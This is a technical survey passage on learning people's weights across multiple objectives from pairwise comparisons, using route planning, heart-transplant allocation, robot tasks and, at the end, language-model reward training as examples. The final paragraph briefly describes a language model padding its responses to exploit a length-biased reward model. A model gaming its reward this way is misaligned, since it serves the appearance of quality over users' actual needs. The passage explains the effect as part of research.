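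The planner now has the best policy for each objective, but those policies are not always enough to learn the user's preferences. Shao and colleagues give an example with four policies worth (8, 4, 2), (1, 2, 3), (7.08, 4.17, 2.92) and (1, 3, 2). Each of the first three is the best on one objective. But the third value vector is 5/6 of the first plus 5/12 of the second, so its utility follows from theirs and asking the user about it would add no information. Only the fourth policy, which isn't the best on any objective, provides the missing information.

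The planner must now find out how much each policy is worth compared with the benchmark. A comparison shows only which option is better, so the planner mixes the benchmark with a "do nothing" policy, which scores zero on every objective. If it follows the fast route with probability 0.7 and otherwise does nothing, the mixture has 0.7 times the utility of the fast route. If the traveller can't say whether this mixture or the cheap route is better, the cheap route is worth about 0.7 times as much as the fast one.

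The planner finds this ratio by binary search between 0 and 4k, which is 12 here. For ratios above 1, it dilutes the cheap route instead of the fast one:

| Ratio tried | Utility on the cheap side | Utility on the fast side | Traveller prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.67 | 5.60 | Fast |
| 3 | 1.33 | 5.60 | Fast |
| 1.5 | 2.67 | 5.60 | Fast |
| 0.75 | 4.00 | 4.20 | Fast |
| 0.375 | 4.00 | 2.10 | Cheap |
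| 0.563 | 4.00 | 3.15 | Cheap |
| 0.656 | 4.00 | 3.68 | Cheap |
| 0.703 | 4.00 | 3.94 | Indistinguishable |

The search ends at 0.703, close to the true ratio of 0.714. The same search for the safe route takes nine questions and ends at 0.961, where the true ratio is 0.964. If the planner sets the benchmark's utility to 1, it has three equations:

8w₁ + 2w₂ + 5w₃ = 1

2w₁ + 4w₂ + 9w₃ = 0.703

5w₁ + 7w₂ + 4w₃ = 0.961

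The solution, scaled so that the weights sum to 1, is (0.51, 0.30, 0.19). With these weights, the planner chooses the ring road, which is the traveller's best route, although it did not appear in any of the 19 questions.

With many travellers, the planner has to question each one but can reuse most of the computation. Only the choice of benchmark depends on the traveller, and there are at most k possible benchmarks, so the planner needs at most k sets of independent policies.

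The "do nothing" policy is harder to arrange than the example suggests. For a trip, Shao and colleagues propose staying at home. But staying at home is also free and safe, so a designer would have to define the cost and safety scores so that it gets zero on both. Other problems have a more natural zero. To find someone's favourite coffee beans, for example, they suggest diluting the coffee with water.

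### How many questions and how much regret

The procedure takes on the order of k log(k/ε) comparisons: k−1 to find the benchmark, plus a binary search for each remaining independent policy. With the same benchmark utility and ε as in the example, it takes at most 22 comparisons for three objectives, 117 for ten and 266 for twenty. This growth is close to linear, which is the minimum for any method.

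Shao and colleagues prove two bounds on the regret of the final policy. The first is proportional to

(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) × ε^(1/3)

where d is the number of dimensions that the value vectors span. It equals k unless some objectives are redundant. The second bound applies to a version of the procedure that discards poorly measured directions, and it is proportional to

k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3)

The factors that depend on k differ enormously:

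| Objectives (k = d) | First bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 360 | 4.5 |
| 4 | about 14,000 | 20 |
| 10 | about 1.2 billion | 147 |

These are upper bounds without their constants, so they show how the guarantee weakens as k grows, not how much utility a traveller should expect to lose. In the worked example, the actual regret was zero. The factors also leave out the length of the trip and the size of the value vectors, which can grow with √k. The appendix proof of the first bound ends with an exponent of d + 16/3 instead of d + 14/3, which would raise the largest figure to about 3.1 billion.

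The first bound is so large because errors can compound. Suppose three routes have value vectors of (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.01). The first and third are nearly identical, so an error of 0.05 in the ratio between them changes the estimate of the third weight by 5. This error does little harm by itself, because the planner chose the third route for having the largest third value of any route. Since that value is only 0.01, an error of 5 in the weight changes a route's estimated value by at most 0.05.

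With several such directions, the errors build on each other. A policy's value vector usually has components in the earlier directions as well as the new one. To find the weight in the new direction, the planner has to subtract what the earlier directions contribute, and its estimates of those contributions are already wrong. In the worst case, each error is a fixed amount b plus √k times the sum of all the earlier errors:

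b, b(√k + 1), b(√k + 1)², …

For ten objectives, each error can be 4.2 times as large as the one before, so the fifth can be 300 times as large as the first.

The second version stops this by ignoring every direction in which no policy reaches further than a threshold δ. The planner then takes the shortest weight vector that satisfies the remaining equations. This vector gives no weight to the ignored directions, so they can't pass on any errors. The traveller may care about those directions, but the policies differ so little in them that the loss from ignoring them is at most proportional to δ. The error from the directions that the planner keeps is proportional to ε/δ². Raising δ increases the loss from the ignored directions and reduces the error from the others, and the two balance when δ is proportional to ε^(1/3).

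The designer has to know ε to set the threshold. The planner can estimate ε by comparing the benchmark with a slightly diluted version of itself. In the example, the traveller would stop noticing the difference once the chance of staying at home fell below 1.8%.

Because of the cube root, the traveller would have to notice differences one-eighth as large to halve either bound. Shao and colleagues don't know whether the cube root is necessary. In an example with three objectives, they show that errors in the weights can become arbitrarily large as two policies become more alike, while no policy's utility is off by more than about 2.4ε. If a bound like this held in general, halving ε would halve it.

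### Showing a policy as a few trips

So far the traveller has compared policies, but a policy lists what to do in every situation, and nobody can judge a car's safety from thousands of entries such as "turn left here". A single trip is easier to picture but can mislead, because it may be an excellent trip from a policy that alternates between excellent and terrible ones. Shao and colleagues therefore show each policy as a *weighted trajectory set*, a list of at most k+1 possible trips with probabilities, chosen so that the weighted average of the trips' scores exactly equals the policy's value vector.

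Such a list always exists because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in k dimensions is also an average of at most k+1 of those points. Suppose travel time is the only objective, and a policy leads to trips of 30, 40 and 60 minutes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of 39 minutes. Three 40-minute trips take as long as two 30-minute trips and one 60-minute trip, so the planner can drop the 40-minute trip by moving 0.2 of its probability to the 30-minute trip and 0.1 to the 60-minute trip. This leaves 30 minutes with a probability of 0.7 and 60 minutes with 0.3, and the average is still 39.

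With 100 states and ten steps, a policy could lead to 100¹⁰ trips, which is too many for the planner to list. It instead builds the trips one step at a time. At each step, it extends every partial trip to each possible next state, then shortens the list to at most k+1 partial trips. With three objectives and 100 states, it never handles more than 400 partial trips at once.

A random sample of trips would be simpler but could miss rare events. If a policy causes a crash on one trip in 1,000, a sample of 100 trips has a 90% chance of containing no crashes. A traveller who cares only about safety might see no difference between that policy and a safe one. A weighted trajectory set must have exactly the right average, so if the safety score counts crashes, the set must include a crash with the correct probability.

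Reading these sets becomes difficult as k grows. With k+1 trips per policy and k scores per trip, the traveller must read up to 2k(k+1) scores to compare two policies, as well as the probabilities. That is 24 scores for three objectives, 220 for ten and 840 for twenty. In the eye-tracking experiment by Spinks and Mortimer, many people skipped attributes when each option had only eight. The traveller would also have to give a crash with a probability of 0.001 its proper weight, neither ignoring it nor basing the whole answer on it.

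The sets can also distort how risky a policy looks. In the example with one objective, the shortened list omits the 40-minute trip, so the travel times seem more spread out than they are. This makes no difference to someone whose utility is a weighted sum of averages, but a traveller who dislikes uncertainty might reject the policy because of it. If averages are all that matters, the planner could show the two value vectors directly, which takes only 20 numbers for ten objectives.

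### Regret and errors in the weights

Both of Shao and colleagues' bounds limit regret and not the error in the weights, for good reason. Suppose the ring road closes, so the fast route is now the best for the traveller with weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Two planners have estimated the weights differently:

| Estimated weights | Distance from the true weights | Fast | Safe | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
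| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.14 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Safe | 0.2 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.28 | 6.8 | 5.0 | Fast | 0 |

The second estimate is twice as far from the truth, but it leads to the right route. The choice depends only on whether 3w₁ − 5w₂ + w₃ is positive, so errors that make this sum even larger don't change the route.

Accurate weights are still useful if the options may change. When the ring road reopens, the first planner correctly chooses it, while the second stays on the fast route and loses 0.4.

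Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show the same effect in a simulated self-driving car. They drew 3,000 weight vectors at random and computed the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in path cost took only a few distinct values, because many weights lead to the same path. They therefore choose questions by regret. From the paths that could still be best, they show the user the two for which following one when the other is best would give the worst result. These pairs also tend to be easy to tell apart. In simulations, the method learned good behaviour faster than one that tried to reduce uncertainty about the weights.

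*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown number in the reward. Proving that the policy was nearly optimal took more questions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) lets the designer choose what counts as a close match between the learned reward and the true one, and selects questions accordingly.

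### When the assumptions fail

If the planner has no model of how traffic develops, Shao and colleagues suggest learning one first and then applying the procedure to it. The regret then also depends on the model's errors. Wang's result on how much data a planner needs doesn't fully cover this case, because it applies to non-negative weights and the search for independent policies uses directions with negative numbers, such as (1, −4, 0). A designer could probably solve this by adding the negative of each objective as another objective, which doubles k.

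The procedure also assumes that the traveller values a 70% chance of a trip at exactly 70% of the trip's value. Someone with a plane to catch may strongly dislike any chance of staying at home. They would then consider the diluted fast route equal to the cheap one only at a probability well above 0.714, and the planner would overestimate the cheap route's value. Drago and colleagues drop the assumption that the planner knows the scores on each objective, and also let the person answer that two options are incomparable.

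A single wrong answer can keep the binary search from ever ending. Suppose the traveller mistakenly prefers the cheap route in the fourth question, when the planner tries a ratio of 0.75. The planner then considers only ratios above 0.75. For all of these, the diluted fast route is better by at least 0.2, so the traveller never gives the answer "indistinguishable" that would end the search. In practice, a designer would need a rule for repeating earlier questions.

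*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that a system can learn the weights efficiently even from unreliable answers, provided it chooses its own questions. If it has to use whatever comparisons are available, it may be unable to recover the weights even when every answer is correct. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) tested a method on simulated users who sometimes answered wrongly. The method came close to the users' hidden weights with fewer answers than the methods it was compared with.

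### A test with heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, carried out the whole process with real people, from comparisons to a finished policy. They asked participants which of two results for the whole system was better, such as more years of life gained or fewer deaths on the waiting list, whereas earlier surveys about organ allocation often asked which of two patients should come first. A computer then worked out which patients to choose. The study used only weighted sums because, for arbitrary increasing utility functions, finding the best outcome for just two people can require information that grows exponentially with k.

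The method has two phases. The first uses up to 30 comparisons to cut the set of possible weights near its centre. This works quickly but can stall before the weights are precise. The second phase adapts a method from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and Gupta, 2025) that finds the best option under unknown weights by comparing options. The system creates millions of imaginary results, each a vector of length 1. The person's favourite is the one with the highest weighted sum, and it points in the same direction as their weights, so finding it reveals the weights.

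To find it, the system has the person rank a small random sample through comparisons, then discards every imaginary result that can't be the favourite given this ranking. Each round removes at least half of the remaining results on average. The guaranteed number of questions grows roughly as k², faster than in Shao and colleagues' procedure, but the system doesn't need a "do nothing" option.

Errors can add up in this method too. If each answer may be off by 0.05 in utility and the system combines four of them to discard a result, that result could be 0.2 better than the current favourite. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest limiting how many answers the system may combine to discard a result. In simulations with six objectives and unreliable answers, their method had 30% less error than Ge and colleagues' algorithm, with about the same number of questions.

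The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 40. This average excludes people who gave up, typically after about eight questions. Each participant then answered ten more random questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% when "too close to call" answers are excluded. The figure rises to 93.6% if predictions may be off by up to 0.1 in utility, but this margin is generous because the current US policy and the optimised one differ by only 0.13.

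Thirteen participants also explained their answers in words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations to language models, which don't have to assume that utility is a weighted sum. The best model predicted 79.2% of the answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference is about four answers out of 130, so it shows that the explanations didn't help but doesn't show that people's utility is linear.

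The researchers averaged everyone's weights and trained a policy on records from early 2019. They then simulated the rest of that year:

| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
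| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The optimised policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients, while the current policy achieved 66%. But most of this gain didn't require anyone's weights, because a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%. The learned weights mainly helped patients from poor areas, whose transplant rate was 66.2% under the optimised policy and 60.8% under the simple rule.

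## Learning the objectives themselves from comparisons

In the previous sections, the planner had every route's score on every objective and only had to learn the traveller's weights. Often those scores aren't available. For example, a designer may want a self-driving car to be comfortable but have no formula for scoring a trip's comfort. The planner then has to learn from comparisons both how to score each objective and how much weight to give it.

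Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer to an ordinary comparison depends only on the difference in overall utility, so the planner learns a trip's total utility but not how much each objective contributes. A trip with a utility of 6 might get 5 from speed and 1 from safety, or the reverse. The total is enough for one traveller with fixed preferences, but not if their priorities change or the planner has to serve other travellers.

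### Letting people answer "incomparable"

Drago and colleagues look for the missing information in answers that designers usually discard. A person compares two trips and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. The "incomparable" answers show the planner which trips involve a conflict between objectives.

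People may also call two trips incomparable because the question is unclear or they lack information. Drago and colleagues model only the answers that come from conflict. In support, they cite a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted. They also cite a 2022 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people who were allowed to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. But a tired traveller might answer "incomparable" to skip a hard question, and the planner would mistake this for conflict.

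The designer doesn't give the planner the objectives but still has to specify how many there are. Drago and colleagues think this is reasonable because a designer usually knows which criteria matter, even without a formula for them. Finding the smallest number of objectives that could explain a set of answers is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model

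The model measures every objective in units of utility, so the weights are already included. If safety matters twice as much to someone, their safety numbers are twice as large. Let δ be the list of k differences in utility between the first trip and the second, and δ̄ their average. Each answer gets a score:

first is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_k) / 2

second is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_k) / 2

equally good: α

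incomparable: γ √((δ₁ − δ̄)² + … + (δ_k − δ̄)²) + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' scores. The square root measures how much the differences vary around their average, and it is large when one trip is much better on some objectives and much worse on others. α and β describe how readily the person answers "equally good" and "incomparable" in general, and γ describes how sensitive they are to conflict between objectives.

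Here are the probabilities for two objectives, time and safety, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5:

| Difference in time and safety | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (4, −4) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| (4, 0) | 51% | 1% | 19% | 29% |

Among the answers that state a preference, the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model applied to the sum of the objectives, so only the "incomparable" answers provide information about the individual objectives.

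The last row of the table shows a weakness. The first trip dominates the second, yet the person calls them incomparable 29% of the time, because the spread measures whether the differences vary in size and ignores whether they have opposite signs. Raising γ makes this worse, but a larger k requires a larger γ. If a trip is far better on nine objectives and far worse on the tenth, "incomparable" should still be the likeliest answer, even though the sum strongly favours that trip. In general, this requires

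γ > (k − 2)√k / (4√(k − 1))

For "better" to be more likely than "incomparable" whenever one trip dominates, γ has to be less than √k / (2√(k − 1)). Both conditions can hold only for two or three objectives. Suppose there are ten objectives, and one trip is x points better on one of them and equal on the other nine. "Better" then scores x/2, while "incomparable" scores more than 2x + β.

### Why training can get stuck

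To fit such a model, a computer minimises a *loss*, which for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. For the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a linear utility function, the loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that no suitable model for the four answers has a convex loss when k is 2 or more. They call a model suitable if its most likely answer is a preference when one trip is far better on everything, "equally good" when there is no difference, and "incomparable" when the trips differ greatly in opposite directions.

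The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a suitable model has a convex loss for each answer, and consider two trips that differ by (x, −x), as x goes from very negative to very positive:

1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability is above 1/4 and its loss stays finite. A convex function that stays finite at both ends of a line must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability for every x. In the middle "equally good" is likelier, so that probability is below 1/2.
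2. "Equally good" is likelier than "incomparable" in the middle and less likely at the ends. With a convex loss, this is possible only if its probability falls to zero at both ends.
3. At each end, the two preference answers therefore share more than 1/2 of the probability. Neither can be as likely as "incomparable", which is below 1/2, so both have a positive probability. By the argument in step 1, their probabilities are constant too.
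4. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Equally good" then has a probability of zero everywhere, although it should be the likeliest answer in the middle.

In the example with γ = 0.5, the loss for an "incomparable" answer is 0.25 when the trips differ by either (4, −4) or (−4, 4), and 1.74 when they don't differ. The answer doesn't show which trip is faster and which is safer, so training can lower the loss by moving toward either difference and may end up at the wrong one.

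If training does find the lowest point, the model's error in predicting answers is at most of the order of

k^(3/2) m / √N

where N is the number of answers and m is the number of features that describe a trip. Going from two objectives to ten requires 125 times as many answers to keep this bound the same. If training stops at a merely local minimum, the bound has a further term, proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", which more answers don't reduce. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a method that finds the lowest point by solving a limited number of convex problems. They leave three or more as an open question.

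The problem may be milder in practice. In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a master's thesis supervised by the same group, Bianconi trained an earlier version of the model ten times on 44,850 simulated comparisons with three objectives. The final losses were all between 5,201.8 and 5,204.7. But runs with nearly equal losses can still find different objectives, as the next result shows.

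Bianconi also tried to restore convexity by giving "incomparable" a constant score, as if it were a tie. The resulting model predicted the simulated person's answers badly. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, its average error was 0.08 or 0.13, depending on how the simulated person answered, compared with 0.004 to 0.008 for the two non-convex models in the thesis.

### What unlimited answers would reveal

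An unknown quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited feedback of a given kind would determine it. Drago and colleagues establish identifiability for their model, assuming the utilities are linear in known features and the questions are varied enough. With 25 features, this requires at least 325 different kinds of pairs, compared with 25 for ordinary comparisons. The questions must also include two pairs whose options differ in the same way but by different amounts, so that the planner can distinguish conflict from a general habit of answering "incomparable".

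The answers then determine the sum of the objectives. They leave the scale of the conflict open, because a person with half the sensitivity and twice the conflict would give exactly the same answers. What else they leave open depends on k:

- With one objective, there is no conflict and no further ambiguity.
- With two objectives, the planner can't tell which is which. It finds two rewards, and someone has to label one "time" and the other "safety".
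- With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

The difference arises because the answer probabilities depend only on the sum and spread of δ. For k = 2, the only other list with the same sum and spread as (a, b) is (b, a). For k = 3, the lists with a given sum and spread form a circle, and the planner can rotate all the objectives around it together without changing any answer.

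Suppose a quick route has utilities of 6, 3 and 3 for time, safety and comfort, and a slow route has 3, 3 and 3. Half a turn replaces each number with twice the route's average minus that number:

| | Quick route | Slow route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objectives | (6, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Rotated objectives | (2, 5, 5) | (3, 3, 3) | (−1, 2, 2) |

Both differences have a sum of 3 and a spread of √6 ≈ 2.45. With the same parameters as before, the person prefers the quick route 41% of the time and the slow one 2% of the time, and calls them equally good 25% of the time and incomparable 31% of the time, whichever row is true. For every other pair of routes, too, the probabilities are the same under both rows. But the quick route dominates the slow one only in the first row. A planner that learned the second row might keep the slow route for travellers who care only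 about the first objective.

This ambiguity comes from the formula for "incomparable", and another formula could remove it. A second model by Bianconi gives each pattern of wins and losses its own score and adds up the probabilities of all the mixed patterns. In that model, "incomparable" is 3.0 times as likely as "first is better" for a difference of (3, 0, 0), and 7.7 times as likely for (−1, 2, 2), so one could tell the two rows apart with enough answers. However, the model also implies that people would usually call the routes incomparable even when one dominates the other. Drago and colleagues suspect that any model with only four answers can identify the objectives only up to some small k.

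### What this means for the policies

A policy can be good even if the planner has the wrong objectives. Rotating the objectives never changes which policy is best for their sum, so the planner can always find the person's favourite policy. But it could also have found this policy with ordinary comparisons.

For other users, the planner multiplies each learned objective by a new weight. Drago and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal for the true objectives if the new weight vector is less than 1/√(k(k − 1)) away from equal weights, where k is the number of objectives. This guarantee covers all possible weight vectors for two objectives, 60% for three, 30% for four, and only 0.06% for ten. Within the covered region, no objective has a weight above 2/k, which is 0.2 for ten objectives.

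For three objectives, the paper gives a weaker guarantee outside this region. No other policy is better on all three objectives at once by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. For more than three objectives, the paper gives no guarantee there.

A Pareto-optimal policy can still be the wrong one for the user. If the learned objectives are rotated by half a turn, a user who asks for weights of 0.5 on speed, 0.25 on safety and 0.25 on comfort gets the policy that is best for weights of 0.17, 0.42 and 0.42. That policy favors safety and comfort, although the user wanted a fast route.

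Because the scale of conflict is unknown, the designer has to guess γ. If the guess is twice the true value, the learned objectives show only half the conflict. With two objectives, the planner then finds only the policies that are best for weights between 0.25 and 0.75, and misses the best policies for people who care almost entirely about one objective.

Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory with a robot on a grid of 25 squares. The objectives are to reach a target in one corner, stay near the top row and keep away from two obstacles. A simulated person, whose answers followed the model exactly, compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step trips. The researchers gave the model the true γ, repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the learned rewards.

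With only the first two objectives, the model recovered the reward for the target almost exactly and found the right pattern for the top row. With all three, part of the penalty for the obstacles appeared in the other two objectives, and the objective for the top row also rewarded reaching the target. A rotation would produce this mixing. The experiment shows that the ambiguity occurs in training, but it doesn't show how real people use the answer "incomparable".

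### How much a report of dominance can tell

There is also a problem with the number of answers. Suppose a person follows a strict rule and states a preference only if one option is better on every objective. If the objectives are independent, each one is like a coin flip between two random options. The first option wins all k flips with probability 2^(−k), and so does the second, so the chance that the two are comparable is

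2 × 2^(−k) = 2^(1−k)

The person always follows the rule, so the information in an answer is simply the uncertainty about which of the three possible answers it will be:

2 × 2^(−k) × k − (1 − 2^(1−k)) log₂(1 − 2^(1−k)) bits

| Objectives (k) | Chance that two options are comparable | Information per answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 0.40 |
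| 10 | 0.2% | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.00004 |

With two objectives, allowing the answer "incomparable" makes each question more informative than a forced choice, which provides at most one bit. The advantage nearly disappears with three objectives, and with four the question is less informative than a forced choice. With ten, the person states a preference in about one of every 512 questions and answers "incomparable" to the rest.

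The table's results depend on the independence assumption. If fast roads also tend to be comfortable, more pairs are comparable than the table shows. If the planner shows only routes on the Pareto front, none of them dominates another, so every answer is "incomparable" and carries no information.

Real people are less strict. Most travellers would accept a trip that is one minute slower if it is much safer, and Drago and colleagues' model allows for this. Their answers also depend on how they trade one objective for another, so they carry information about the travellers' weights, whereas answers that followed the strict rule would carry none.

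Holding most objectives equal would help, since a question in which only two objectives differ provides 1.5 bits of information. But a planner that hasn't yet learned the objectives can't identify which trips are equal on them.

### Telling people which weights to use

One remedy is to include the weights in the question. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), a person sees two stretches of behaviour and a weight vector, and says which is better under those weights. For example, the person might be asked which of two trips is better if time counts for 0.5, safety for 0.3 and comfort for 0.2. The person can also answer that the two are equal or that it is unclear which is better.

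The planner trains a reward model with k outputs. It multiplies the outputs by the given weights, adds up the results over each trip, and puts the difference between the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. This removes the ambiguity from rotations. With weights of (1, 0, 0), the person in the earlier example would prefer the quick route if the true objectives were those in the first row of the table and the slow route if they were those in the second, so a single error-free answer would tell them apart.

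Mu and colleagues prove that if a person can answer correctly for every pair and every weight vector, their answers can be used to find every policy that is best for some weighted sum of the objectives. Questions about one objective at a time are enough to find the whole Pareto front, including its concave parts. These questions are also the easiest to answer, since the person only has to say, for example, which trip is safer.

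The method collects feedback in rounds during training. After each round, it updates the reward model, recalculates the rewards for all stored experience and continues training a weight-conditioned policy with the algorithm of Yang and colleagues. Mu and colleagues compared this with the same algorithm trained on the true rewards. They used five tasks with two to six objectives, including the fruit game with six nutrients, and ran each with five random seeds.

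In the fruit game, the learned rewards led to a higher hypervolume than the true rewards and the same expected utility. In a task with three objectives, where an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies, expected utility was close to the best possible, but hypervolume was lower. The researchers suggest that the reward model was imprecise because rewards in this task are rare.

In the two more realistic tasks, the method beat training on the true rewards. It had higher expected utility in managing an energy store, which had two objectives, and did better on both measures in driving on a three-lane highway, which had three. A program calculated the answers from the true rewards, so they contained no extra information, but the learned reward may have been easier to train on. On the highway, the system trained on the true rewards improved at first, then got much worse and recovered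 slowly. Mu and colleagues think it became too focused on speed.

The program that gave the answers made no mistakes and was not subject to fatigue. Each round required 3,000 answers, one for each of 300 pairs under each of 10 weight vectors. A person who took ten seconds per answer would need more than eight hours for each of the many rounds.

Each question is also hard to answer. Drago and colleagues object that people would have to score each trip on each objective before they could apply the weights. If people could do that reliably, they could rate the objectives directly. They would also have to allow for the scale of each objective, which people tend to do too little when they state their own weights.

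### One teacher for each objective

Another remedy is to ask different people. A safety engineer, a passenger and the owner of a taxi company could each compare trips by their own standards, and the planner could learn a separate reward from each. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward model per teacher, so the number of objectives, k, is the number of teachers. Each answer comes from a known teacher, so the planner can't mix up the objectives.

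The system first explores without reward to collect varied behaviour. It then alternates between questioning the teachers and training six policies, each with different weights on the teachers' rewards. The policies share their stored experience, and the system recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward models change.

The main version also borrows from Mu and colleagues. Each teacher has a known set of weights on the features that the environment rewards, such as speed and energy use, and answers each question under weights close to these. For a teacher with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first weight typically varies by about 0.09 from question to question. This version again requires people to judge by given weights. In a simpler version, the system learns an ordinary reward from each teacher's answers without knowing any weights. Adikari and colleagues found that this version still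 learned good compromises on a simulated cheetah, but with somewhat lower returns and more variation between runs. It requires the least from people, since each teacher only has to say which behaviour they prefer.

They tested the main version with two simulated teachers on four tasks, and compared it with the method of Mu and colleagues, which they call PbMORL. The table shows the hypervolume of the learned policies, and how closely the learned rewards ranked individual situations in the same order as the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

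| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, PbMORL | Match, LEMUR | Match, PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 11,000 | 10,900 | – | – |
| Hopping robot | 3.67 million | 2.27 million | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Running cheetah | 48.6 million | 49.0 million | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Closing a drawer | 2.40 million | 3.03 million | 0.52 | 0.23 |

LEMUR was clearly better in hypervolume only with the hopping robot. The difference on the drawer task was well within the variation between runs. PbMORL was also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because it assumes a single person with consistent opinions but learned from the pooled answers of two teachers who disagreed.

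Two simpler methods hardly improved during training. One trained a single reward model on everyone's answers, and the other trained a single policy on the average of the teachers' rewards. Adikari and colleagues take this as evidence that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms learning. That explanation is doubtful for the second method, because the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise. A likelier cause is that this method trained one policy instead of six that shared their experience. Switching off sharing in LEMUR reduced its performance more than removing the initial exploration or no longer recalculating the rewards did.

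LEMUR still performed well when the teachers disagreed more. On the cheetah task, Adikari and colleagues changed the teachers' weights from (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). For both teachers, LEMUR still achieved more than 90% of the improvement over random behaviour that came from training on the true rewards. Performance also remained reasonable when 15% of the answers were wrong. With three and four teachers, the results stayed close to those from training on the true rewards.

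Each teacher in the cheetah task answered 3,900 questions by default, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. Each teacher's reward model needs its own answers, so the total number of questions grows in proportion to the number of teachers, k. At 260 questions each, ten teachers would answer 2,600 in total. The work per person stays the same, which is an advantage over asking one person about ten objectives.

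The length of the clips shown in each question mattered more than how the clips were chosen. With 300 questions per teacher, clips of 50 steps led to better final policies than single steps. Choosing the clips on which the reward models were most uncertain, rather than choosing at random, gave only a small further gain.

In a small trial, the authors themselves were the two human teachers. One preferred a cheetah that ran fast, and the other preferred calm movement with little effort. Each compared 200 pairs of short videos in less than 30 minutes. Policies trained for the first teacher alone ran with long, bounding strides, while those trained for the second moved with a low, crouched gait. One of the policies trained on both teachers' answers balanced the two styles. The trial shows that people can give this kind of feedback quickly, but these two knew the method well, and the paper gives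 no measure of how satisfied they were with the result.

Learning from separate teachers also doesn't determine how much weight each teacher should get. One teacher's learned utilities may be twice as large as another's only because the first teacher answers more consistently. LEMUR therefore doesn't try to learn the weights and instead offers its six policies to choose from. A traveller who answers without error can find a favourite among them with five comparisons, but a group of teachers who disagree would need another way to decide.

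## Feedback on many criteria in training language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text. People judge the finished response. Researchers in this field usually call the objectives *criteria*. If a response should be accurate, helpful, safe, polite and of a suitable length, then k = 5. Yet annotators, the people who label training data, often say only which of two responses is better.

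### What happens to one overall label

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe the standard procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. It starts with a reward model r, which gives each response y to a prompt x a single number. For every pair in which an annotator chose y₊ over y₋, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

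where σ turns the difference in reward into a probability by the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π₀)

The second term measures how far the model has moved from its starting version π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, uses no separate reward model and instead fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities.

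Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and an annotator compares a short, blunt, correct response with a longer, friendlier one that contains a mistake. If the annotator picks the longer one, the label doesn't show whether they chose it for its tone, detail or length, or whether they noticed the mistake. If friendly responses in the data also tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model can then get more reward by padding its responses.

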